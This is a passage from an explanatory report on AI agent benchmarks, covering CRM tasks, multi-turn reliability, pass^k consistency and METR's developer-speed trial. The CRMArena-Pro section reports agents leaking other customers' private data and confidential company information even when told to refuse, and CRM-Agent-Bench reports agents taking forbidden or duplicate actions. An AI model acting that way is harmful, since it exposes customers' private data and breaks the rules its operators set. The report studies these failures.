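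Huang and colleagues tested the agents only in ReAct, a general scaffold that has the model write down a thought before each action. The newest models in the study were versions from March and April 2025. The Decoder's *Salesforce's CRM benchmark finds AI agents struggle in real-world business scenarios* points out that OpenAI's o3 was missing.

### Requests the agent should refuse

Another 480 questions test whether an agent will keep information confidential. They fall into three groups:

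- A customer asks for someone else's private information. One asks about Jackson Kim's order, for example, without being Jackson Kim.
- An outsider asks for internal figures, such as how long the company's sales take to close.
- An outsider asks for confidential company knowledge. One example is what can earn a customer a discount beyond the standard one for volume.

The right response is always to refuse, and GPT-4o judges whether the agent did. With its ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the requests for the business firm. The researchers then added rules that named the three kinds of request and told the agent that it must decline them. They also measured whether the rules affected performance on the two customer-facing tasks. These are some of the one-message results for the business firm, in percent:

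| Model | Refusals without rules | Refusals with rules | Task score without rules | Task score with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4 | 24.2 | 38.8 | 33.1 |
| o1 | 0.4 | 24.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 34.2 | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 62.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 1.7 | 20.6 | 22.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that confidentiality rules lower task performance. On tasks given in one message, only two of the nine models clearly did worse with the rules. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points, more than a fifth of its score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 5.7. The other seven changed by less than one point or improved. The evidence is stronger for tasks spread over several messages, where seven models scored lower and Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 26.1% to 15.1%. The rules also worked less well over several messages, with GPT-4o refusing 26.7% of requests for confidential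 information, compared with 34.2% in one message.

The near-zero figures are less damning than they look, because the judge is told to count any attempt to answer as a failure, even if the agent reveals nothing. An agent that searched for Jackson Kim's order and reported finding nothing would fail, for example. Some of the secrets are also hard to recognize. It is ordinary for a customer to ask about discounts, and the standard instructions don't tell the agent that the answer is confidential.

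These excuses are weaker once the rules are in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro was explicitly told to decline and still failed to refuse about three quarters of the requests. This is good evidence that a company in 2025 could not protect its records just by telling an agent to keep them secret. It would have needed to restrict which records the agent could open.

### How Salesforce used the result

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for building and running AI agents. Its post *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* cites the 58% and 35% as proof that "generic" agents are "simply not enterprise-ready" and presents Agentforce as the solution. Huang and colleagues did not test Agentforce, so their study does not support the claim that it is the solution. For that claim, the post offers customer stories, including one about an accounting firm for which Agentforce resolved 70%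 of administrative chats during the firm's busiest weeks. Those chats were different from the study's tasks, and no generic agent was tested on them for comparison.

The post also makes the generic agents look worse than they were. Their instructions included the database's structure and they could search the records, but the post describes them as working without context from the company's data and metadata. It reports that agents failed to gather the necessary information in nearly half of "our test cases (9 out of 20)", but the researchers had picked all 20 conversations because the agent failed in them.

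A company that sells a platform benefits from a benchmark on which models do badly on their own. *Sales Research Agent and Sales Research Bench* (Bhol, 2025) introduced a similar benchmark from Microsoft, with 200 sales questions, on which Microsoft's own agent beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 13 points out of 100 and ChatGPT-5 by 24.

There are reasons to take CRMArena-Pro more seriously than Salesforce's marketing. The researchers released the questions and code, so others can rerun the tests, and the paper doesn't promote Agentforce. The peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026, and the abstract keeps the same headline figures (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026). Peer review lends some support to the method, but it doesn't make the results more current and has no bearing on the claims about Agentforce.

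Lai, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, tested part of Salesforce's argument in *CRMWeaver*. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on business tasks from the predecessor of CRMArena-Pro and gave it a memory of procedures that had worked on similar questions. In the one-message version of CRMArena-Pro, its average score rose from 19.9% to 55.6% for the business firm and from 20.3% to 57.1% for the consumer firm. Almost all of the gain came from the training, since the memory alone raised the scores by about four points.

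So Salesforce seems to be right that adapting an agent to this kind of work helps a great deal, but Lai and colleagues did so without Salesforce's platform. Their improvement may not carry over fully to other work, because the training included some of the same types of question as the test, such as which states close cases fastest. The improvement was also uneven. On database questions for the business firm, the small model scored 73% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58%, but the small model scored only 27% on policy compliance.

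### Newer models and newer benchmarks

No model released in 2026 appears to have a published score on the multi-turn version of CRMArena-Pro. Lai and colleagues tested some slightly newer models than the original study did, but only on the single-message version. The best of these, the open model Kimi K2, scored 54.3% and 55.8% for the two firms, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Salesforce has meanwhile moved on to other benchmarks, on which agents do far better. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 97 tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a mock database. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 91% of them, and Koa, Salesforce's own model, completed 87%. Most of the difference between 91% and the 35% reported a year and a half earlier must come from the tasks and the scaffold rather than from newer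 models, because GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, around the same time as the newest models in the original study, already completed 82% of the 97 tasks.

Later that month, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) published *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a larger set of 555 tasks, also from Salesforce. They criticize CRMArena-Pro for mainly checking answers, and they also check what the agent did. In one example, the agent gave the customer correct information about a $15.50 purchase but had processed it twice, which doubled the customer's loyalty points. Judging four of the agents only by their replies would have overstated their success rate by about 11 percentage points.

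Even under these stricter rules, the 16 systems completed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first, ahead of Claude Opus 5. Over three runs, Gemini averaged 86% and completed 78% of the tasks all three times, so it was fairly consistent but still failed some tasks that it could do. Customer support was by far the hardest area, with an average of 56% and no system above 68%.

These tasks are probably easier than those in CRMArena-Pro too, since GPT-4.1 Nano, a very small model from April 2025, completed 64% of them. The scaffold also helps by sorting each user message into a category and giving the agent the instructions and tools for that category. The agent therefore starts with much of the company knowledge that agents in CRMArena-Pro had to ask for. Banerjee and colleagues did not run the same models without this help, so how much it matters is unknown.

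Their results on forbidden behavior look much better than the old confidentiality scores. In 165 of the tasks, the agent must avoid certain actions, such as using another customer's details or changing a protected record, and the systems avoided them in 91% of attempts. But an agent can pass this check by doing nothing, and the scaffold sometimes hides the forbidden tool. The systems finished the job without breaking the rules in only 67% of attempts.

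Newer models have done less well in tests from outside Salesforce. The software company ServiceNow built a benchmark of office operations in areas such as customer service, personnel and IT support, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran it independently. In Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (July 2026), Claude Fable 5 completed the most tasks, 51%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50% and GPT-5.5 with 47%. Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks, but as in TheAgentCompany, a task counts only if the agent passes all of its checks. In one task, the agent had to prepare a folder with four documents for outside auditors and mark two IT incidents as resolved. It would have scored zero if it had closed the incidents instead. All the details of that task came in a single message, so the agent did not have to ask for anything.

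## Why agents do worse over several turns and repeated attempts

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a drop similar to the one from 58% to 35% in CRMArena-Pro, but with programming, arithmetic and other common requests. This suggests that the drop in CRMArena-Pro was not peculiar to sales records or to a simulated manager who held back the company's rules. The researchers, from Microsoft and Salesforce, tested plain language models rather than agents, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong because the models had no websites or pop-ups to get stuck on.

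### One instruction in several pieces

Laban and Hayashi took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces, which they call shards. In one school math problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60 and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting might say three hours, and it then has to abandon that answer to reach the right one, five hours.

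Another model, GPT-4o mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave the right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Models could therefore answer several times, but had only one chance when they got the whole instruction at once. The 600 instructions covered six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of documents. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each form.

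Every model did worse on every kind of task, and on average the models lost 39% of their single-message score. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of database queries right when given complete instructions and 44% when given them in pieces. Its arithmetic score fell from 90% to 64%. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost about as much as the others.

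Models kept 95% of their original score when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, so the new wording does not explain the drop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse even when the instruction came in only two pieces. In translation, however, two models did about as well when they received a document two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one.

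Laban and Hayashi think their simulation understates the problem because real users are less orderly and may never supply all the facts. That is plausible, but real users can also tell a model that it has made a mistake, while the simulated user was designed only to reveal the next piece of information.

### Why the models got lost

Models often guess what the user has not told them yet. On the programming and arithmetic tasks, they scored 30.9% when they first proposed an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when they waited until the last fifth. On the other four kinds of task, they usually answered straight away. This comparison is observational, and the problems on which models answered early may differ from those on which they waited. But it is consistent with CRMArena-Pro, where models that asked more questions tended to score higher.

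Early wrong guesses seem to hurt a model's answers even after it has all the facts. Laban and Hayashi tested whether a reminder would help by adding a last message that repeated everything the user had revealed. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1% without this recap and 76.6% with it. It scored 90.9% when it got the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. Since the recap contained all the facts, the remaining gap of 14 points presumably comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Models also seem to patch their old answers instead of starting again, since even the correct Python programs were 27% longer when the instructions had come in pieces.

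Long histories can also make models overlook some of what the user said. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in each of eight messages. In the final summaries, 20% of the citations were to documents from the eighth message, compared with 8% each for the second and third. This problem probably affects agents more than chatbots, because every web page or database record an agent opens adds to the history.

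Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to have the model consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. A scaffold can't easily do the same, because there is no telling in advance which message will be the last. The researchers tried repeating all the earlier facts in every message, but this raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1% to 65.3%.

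Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models' abilities are intact and that performance drops because the models misjudge what the user intends. They report a method that significantly reduces the drop in several models. The two explanations overlap, since a model that answers too early has also misjudged what the user wants. But if Liu and colleagues are right, developers may be able to fix much of the problem without waiting for more capable models.

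### Lost ability and lost consistency

A model's average can fall because it can no longer do some tasks, or because it now does them only some of the time. Laban and Hayashi used their ten runs per instruction to separate the two:

- Aptitude is the model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, or how well it does in its best runs.
- Unreliability is the gap between its 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores on the same instruction.

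A model whose average falls from 90% to 60% has lost aptitude if it now solves the same six problems out of ten every time and never solves the other four. If it instead solves nine of the ten about two times in three, its aptitude is still 90% and only its reliability has fallen.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The typical gap between good and bad runs at the same task reached about 50 points. These measures exaggerate the contrast between the two changes. Four of the six kinds of task have only right and wrong answers, and on those a model gets the maximum aptitude score if it succeeds in as few as two runs out of ten. The small loss of aptitude therefore shows only that the models could still solve most of the problems occasionally.

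Lowering a model's temperature setting makes its choice of each word less random. With complete instructions, the lowest setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even when the simulated user also had the lowest setting. Laban and Hayashi explain that a one-word difference in an early reply can change the course of the rest of the conversation.

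### Success on every attempt

The usual measure of an agent's consistency comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer service benchmark built at the company Sierra. GPT-4 plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the business's policy and update the database. A program then compares the database with the only correct result. The customer wants the same thing in every run of a task, but the wording of the conversation varies.

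pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has tried a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

For an agent that succeeds in six of ten attempts, pass^2 is 33%, because both attempts succeed in 15 of the 45 possible pairs. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems where a test can pick out a correct answer, but not airline bookings, where the first attempt may already have cancelled a passenger's flight.

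GPT-4o, the best agent at the time, completed 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row only 1.7% of the time (0.6^8). Yao and colleagues found that it did so just under 25% of the time (a measure called pass^8), which is poor but far higher than independent attempts would produce.

The difference arises because tasks are not equally hard. An agent might, for example, always solve 22 of 100 tasks, never solve 13, and have a 60% chance of solving each of the other 65 on any attempt. On average it would solve the 22 easy tasks and 39 of the 65, or 61%. It would succeed in all eight attempts on the 22 easy tasks and about one of the 65, so its pass^8 would be about 23%. Other mixtures would also fit GPT-4o's results, but its success rates must have varied a lot between tasks. Yao and colleagues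 observed such variation when they ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each of the shop's tasks.

The agents' mistakes also resemble those of the models Laban and Hayashi tested. When a customer had several requests, GPT-4o sometimes forgot the ones from the start of the conversation. In another task, a customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, but the agent stopped after checking one.

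### Do small errors add up?

Marcus points out that a task with many steps offers many chances for error. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. At 95% per step, it would complete a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). To complete half of its tasks, it would need to get 96.6% of steps right if they had 20 steps each, and 99.3% if they had 100.

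The formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over tasks. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but it completes 56% of its 20-step tasks because its mistakes cluster in the same tasks. Pass^8 stays well above 1.7% for the same reason.

The other assumption is that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it gets 5% of steps wrong but notices and fixes four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks. So an agent's success on long tasks may depend as much on how well it repairs mistakes as on how many it makes.

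Agents seem to cope well with problems they can see. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues made agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time. According to the study's results website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. But a failed tool usually returns an error message or no answer, whereas an agent's own wrong assumption often looks like progress.

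Models are worse at repairing their own mistakes. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote programs and then revised them as the user's requirements changed over eight turns. Depending on the model, something that had worked stopped working in 40% to 73% of the tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. A coding agent that tests its program after every change would notice many of these faults.

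Agents cannot fix some of their mistakes. The shop in τ-bench allows only one exchange per order. When a customer asked to exchange two items, GPT-4o exchanged the first one immediately, so it could not exchange the second.

Given these objections, 0.95^20 is a poor forecast of how often an agent will succeed. The formula is most accurate when mistakes are hard to see or impossible to undo. Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that this is often the case in conversations with incomplete instructions, because the model treats its early guesses as facts.

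### Newer models in long conversations

Newer models still do worse over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in conversations where the user adds details or changes their mind. Models lost up to about 30% of the accuracy they reached with a single message. On software tasks, several agents, including GPT-5.1, easily used up their limit of 100 tool calls.

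*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the splitting method to questions that require several facts to answer. Access to a search system improved the answers, but models still did worse when the question came in pieces. The best search method had the largest drop, and the models with the highest scores did not always have the smallest drops.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' medical questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up, a larger drop than GPT-4o's, from 58.2 to 50.2. But the follow-up questions may be harder, and the benchmark has no comparison in which models receive them in a single message.

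There is also evidence of progress. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants keep using the right evidence from a user's history as the state of the conversation changes. GPT-5 did so in all three states in 76 of 100 cases. Its retention score was 94%, compared with 74% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The open models mostly did much worse. This suggests a strong model can keep track of a long history, although that is a different skill from asking for missing information.

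### Has consistency kept up with average success?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require a general assistant to browse the web and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that contained errors. They conclude that accuracy rose a lot while reliability improved only slightly. Their reliability score combines consistency with measures of how well an agent copes with changes, such as a reworded instruction, and how well its stated confidence matches its results.

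The conclusion depends partly on how they measure consistency. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time, but it also scores 1 if the agent always fails. (The first version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers spotted the mistake.)

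An agent can therefore be consistent and bad at its job. The accuracy and consistency scores below are for the airline tasks and come from the tracker's pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The last two columns are calculated from those scores by assuming three runs per task, which fits the scores better than the five runs the study describes.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved every time |
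|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 of 26 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points, and the share of tasks that the agent solved every time rose from a little under half to about 70%. The consistency score barely moved. It does not reflect most of this improvement because it stays the same when an agent that always failed a task starts to solve it every time. Measured by pass^k, consistency on these tasks has improved about as fast as average success, though 26 tasks are a small sample.

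Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success because a company can plan around tasks that an agent always fails, but not around failures that change from run to run. GPT-5.5 is only slightly more consistent than GPT-5.2, with mixed results across runs on five tasks, compared with six for GPT-5.2.

The study also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Weak models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time. The three most consistent agents in the tracker's GAIA table complete only 20% to 35% of the tasks.

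Results were less encouraging on GAIA than on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5's overall consistency, which also counts whether it takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. Princeton University reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA. Perhaps open-ended research leaves more room for runs to diverge than customer service does. The scaffold may also have affected the results, since the study used only one for each benchmark. On Princeton University's *HAL*, an older leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a test of scientific programming after the team switched to a scaffold based on Claude Code.

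An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could tell which of its attempts had failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was. They then paired successes with failures and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 72%, but on GAIA the newer models were no better at this than the older ones, and some were worse.

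Another benchmark, CAR-bench, ranks agents by pass^3, the share of tasks they solve in all three attempts. In results from the first half of 2026, GPT-4.1 averaged 46% and had a pass^3 of 37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 was 21 points higher on both measures, at 67% and 58%. But newer models do not always improve on both. GPT-5.2 had a higher average than GPT-5 (68% compared with 65%) but a slightly lower pass^3 (53% compared with 54%). Opus 4.6 solved 80% of the basic tasks in all three attempts, but only 46% of the disambiguation tasks, which test how an agent handles an unclear request.

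## The 2025 METR trial: experienced developers were slower with AI tools

Becker and colleagues set out to measure whether AI saves people time, which benchmarks such as τ-bench and CRMArena-Pro cannot show. The programmers in their trial expected AI tools to make them faster and afterwards believed the tools had done so, but the recorded times indicate that they were slower.

### Earlier studies of AI coding tools

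Most earlier experiments had found that AI sped programmers up. Peng and colleagues reported in 2023 that developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that developers at Google were about 21% faster with AI. Both studies used artificial tasks, which Becker and colleagues consider a poor guide to ordinary work because a developer can do them without knowing a large project. A simple web server also probably resembles much of the code the models were trained on.

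Other studies looked at real work but counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). AI can raise both numbers without helping developers get more done, since it may write longer code and developers may split the same work into more pull requests. METR avoided this problem by timing developers on tasks they had described before the coin flip.

### The developers and their tasks

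The researchers looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Of the 51 developers who filled out a first survey, fewer than a third took part in the trial. Their projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The average developer had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it.

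METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway, mostly fixing bugs and adding features. It asked them to break up any task that would take more than two hours. By coin flip, METR allowed AI on 136 tasks and forbade it on 110, for an average of about 15 tasks per developer.

When a task allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after a half-hour call that included basic training in Cursor. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

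### How the trial recorded time

Developers reported their own working time in two parts. The first covered all work before submitting the change for review, including understanding the problem, writing the code and testing it. The second covered corrections after another developer had reviewed the change. Only active work counted, not time spent waiting for a reviewer. About one task in nine never got a review during the study, and for those the researchers filled in the average correction time of the other tasks in the same condition.

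People can misremember or misreport their hours, so the developers also recorded their screens. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on self-reported times and 25% based on the lengths of the recordings. In 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, Becker and colleagues found three in which the developer used it anyway, at least once by accident. They had already excluded another developer for widespread cheating.

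### Estimating the effect

The simplest estimate divides the average time with AI by the average time without it, which gives a slowdown of 34%. But the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the draw, developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI on average, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

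log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

Here, time is how long the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and forecast is how long the developer had expected the task to take without AI. The coefficient β therefore compares times with and without AI on tasks that developers had expected to take equally long. Because the equation uses logarithms, the proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so the reported slowdown of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

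The researchers also calculated the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing new samples of developers from the 16, and then of tasks from each developer, which produced a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval starts at a 2% slowdown, a wider one could easily include no effect. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI slowed down these 16 developers than that it would have slowed down others like them.

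### Forecasts, beliefs and measured times

The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. The experts knew the design of the trial, the projects and how much experience the developers had with AI tools, and they could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. For work that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and results come to:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
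|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (95% interval 102 to 139) |

The gap between the developers' belief and the measured result is better supported than the slowdown. Even the lower end of the interval, 102 minutes, is well above the 80 minutes the developers estimated. METR (2025) also expects this gap to appear in more settings than the slowdown.

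The 80-minute figure is rougher than it looks, though. It comes from a single survey question about all of a developer's tasks, and the exit interviews took place up to about six weeks after the last task. No developer did the same task twice, so they could compare their AI-assisted work only with a guess about how long it would have taken without AI.

The developers' mistake was mostly about AI's overall effect. They were reasonably good at predicting how long individual tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected the largest time savings, of at least a third.

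Perhaps AI made the work feel easier, and developers mistook this for speed. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues think they must have been getting some real value from it, and doubt that they kept it only because they mistakenly thought it made them faster.

### Where the time went

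To see how developers spent their time, METR had people label the activity in screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. The analysis covers 74 recordings, 44 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

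In tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's work and about 4% waiting for it, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. Adding these minutes together doesn't explain the 19 extra minutes, because AI also saved some of the time developers would have spent writing code. The labelers started with the shorter recordings, so the shares may be different for long tasks.

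### Five likely explanations

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not tell for the other ten. Random assignment helps little here because it determined only whether a developer could use AI, not how well the developer knew the code or how large the project was. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons within a small set of tasks and from the developers' remarks.

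Developers' familiarity with the work is among the best-supported explanations for the slowdown, though the researchers call the evidence moderate. In the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with each kind of task beforehand. AI slowed them down more when they had a lot of experience or needed little documentation. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said of a specialized part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

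The AI's suggestions were also unreliable. Developers rejected most of them, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and starting again without it. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. This shows that developers lost a lot of time to the suggestions, but not that they lost more time than they saved.

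The evidence that the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown is weaker. Developers complained that the AI made unrelated edits in large files or introduced as many errors as it fixed. The researchers' only other evidence is a comparison with earlier studies, which found speedups on much smaller programs but also used different tasks, tools and participants.

Developers also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down. One said that a particular line had to stay so the code would keep working in an odd case involving older versions, which the model could not have known. This explanation is plausible, but only developers' comments like this one support it. It also overlaps with familiarity, since someone who has worked on a project for five years knows more of its unwritten rules.

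The remaining explanation is over-optimism. Developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, so a slowdown was possible only if they didn't notice or didn't mind. There is strong evidence that they misjudged the tools, but over-optimism can explain only why they kept using AI, not why it slowed them down.

An unfamiliar editor probably does not explain the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when they used AI. Outdated models are not a good explanation either, because most developers used some of the best models available at the time.

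### Did the developers need more practice?

Willison, who uses AI tools heavily, suspected in July 2025 that the trial mainly showed how long people take to learn the tools. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied that some earlier studies had found a speedup among developers who had no more experience with their tools than METR's participants had. Over 90% of METR's participants had also used language models before, and Cursor closely resembles VSCode, an editor most of them knew.

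Rush also raised the possibility that developers who rely on AI for a long time become worse at working without it. AI would then appear to save them more time, partly because they had become slower without it.

The data offer little support for a short learning curve. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI hardly changes the result, and the slowdown does not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. A longer learning curve is harder to rule out. In the original analysis, only one developer had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. Willison cited this to support his theory.

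After the paper came out, however, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed this developer down. Including both developers lowers the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, and Rush agrees that the trial provides little evidence about skills that take hundreds of hours to learn.

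Four of the 16 developers were faster with AI. One of them, Quentin Anthony, took 38% less time, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). Anthony attributed the others' slowdowns to developers treating the tools "more like a magic bullet", not to a lack of skill. His result is weak evidence either way, because a typical developer did only about 15 tasks and individual estimates are much less certain than the overall one.

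### Who took part, and which tasks they chose

Developers who depend on AI may have avoided a study that would bar them from using it on about half their tasks. Nobody mentioned this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for that reason. This problem was much more serious in METR's second experiment.

The developers also chose the tasks, and they usually submitted smaller ones than they normally work on, partly because of the two-hour limit. One described the tasks as "sampled from the small end". Small, clearly defined tasks should suit AI, but they also suit an expert who already knows the code. Becker and colleagues say they cannot tell which effect is larger.

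Some developers may also have held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. This would not create a false slowdown among the tasks they submitted, because the coin flips came after submission. But the trial could then have missed work on which AI would have saved a lot of time.

### Pay, effort and quality

Because METR paid by the hour, developers earned more if they took longer. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished task but worried that developers would split up their work or lower their standards. The researchers expect hourly pay to have had little effect. Hourly pay also applied to all tasks, so it would explain the slowdown only if it lengthened the tasks done with AI more than the others.

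The developers knew they were in a study of AI tools, and several said this sometimes led them to overuse AI. Those who described themselves as experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it normally. The groups are too small to show whether the difference is real.

Developers might also have taken longer because they did more. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task. But a difference at least that large would appear about 16% of the time by chance alone, and more code does not necessarily mean more useful work. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks also slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down more if this explanation were right.

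There is also little evidence that the extra time produced better code. The researchers judged the changes to be of similar quality with and without AI. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes correcting work done with AI and 9 minutes correcting work done without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The same projects with an agent working alone

Critics often cite the trial in arguments about agents, although the developers were directing the AI. A month after the paper came out, METR's *Research Update* (2025) described a small test of an agent working alone. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each.

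The agent's code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that the project could have accepted without further work. Four of the 15 had passed all the original tests, but none of those four included adequate new tests, and three had poor documentation or formatting. Most large projects require these things because hundreds of people have to work with the same code.

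This helps explain how a model could do well on coding benchmarks but fail to speed developers up. Many benchmarks check only whether the code works. According to METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of a set of software tasks that take people around an hour, which is broadly similar to its 38% score on these somewhat longer tasks. But someone still had to bring the code up to the project's standards.

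METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that passed the tests, and 42 minutes on average across all 15 attempts. The second figure is a little over half of the original 1.3 hours, which would suggest that the agent saved time. Both figures are probably too optimistic as a measure of real work, because the reviewers could compare the agent's code with a finished human solution, which a developer starting a new task would not have. They also describe their estimates as very rough.

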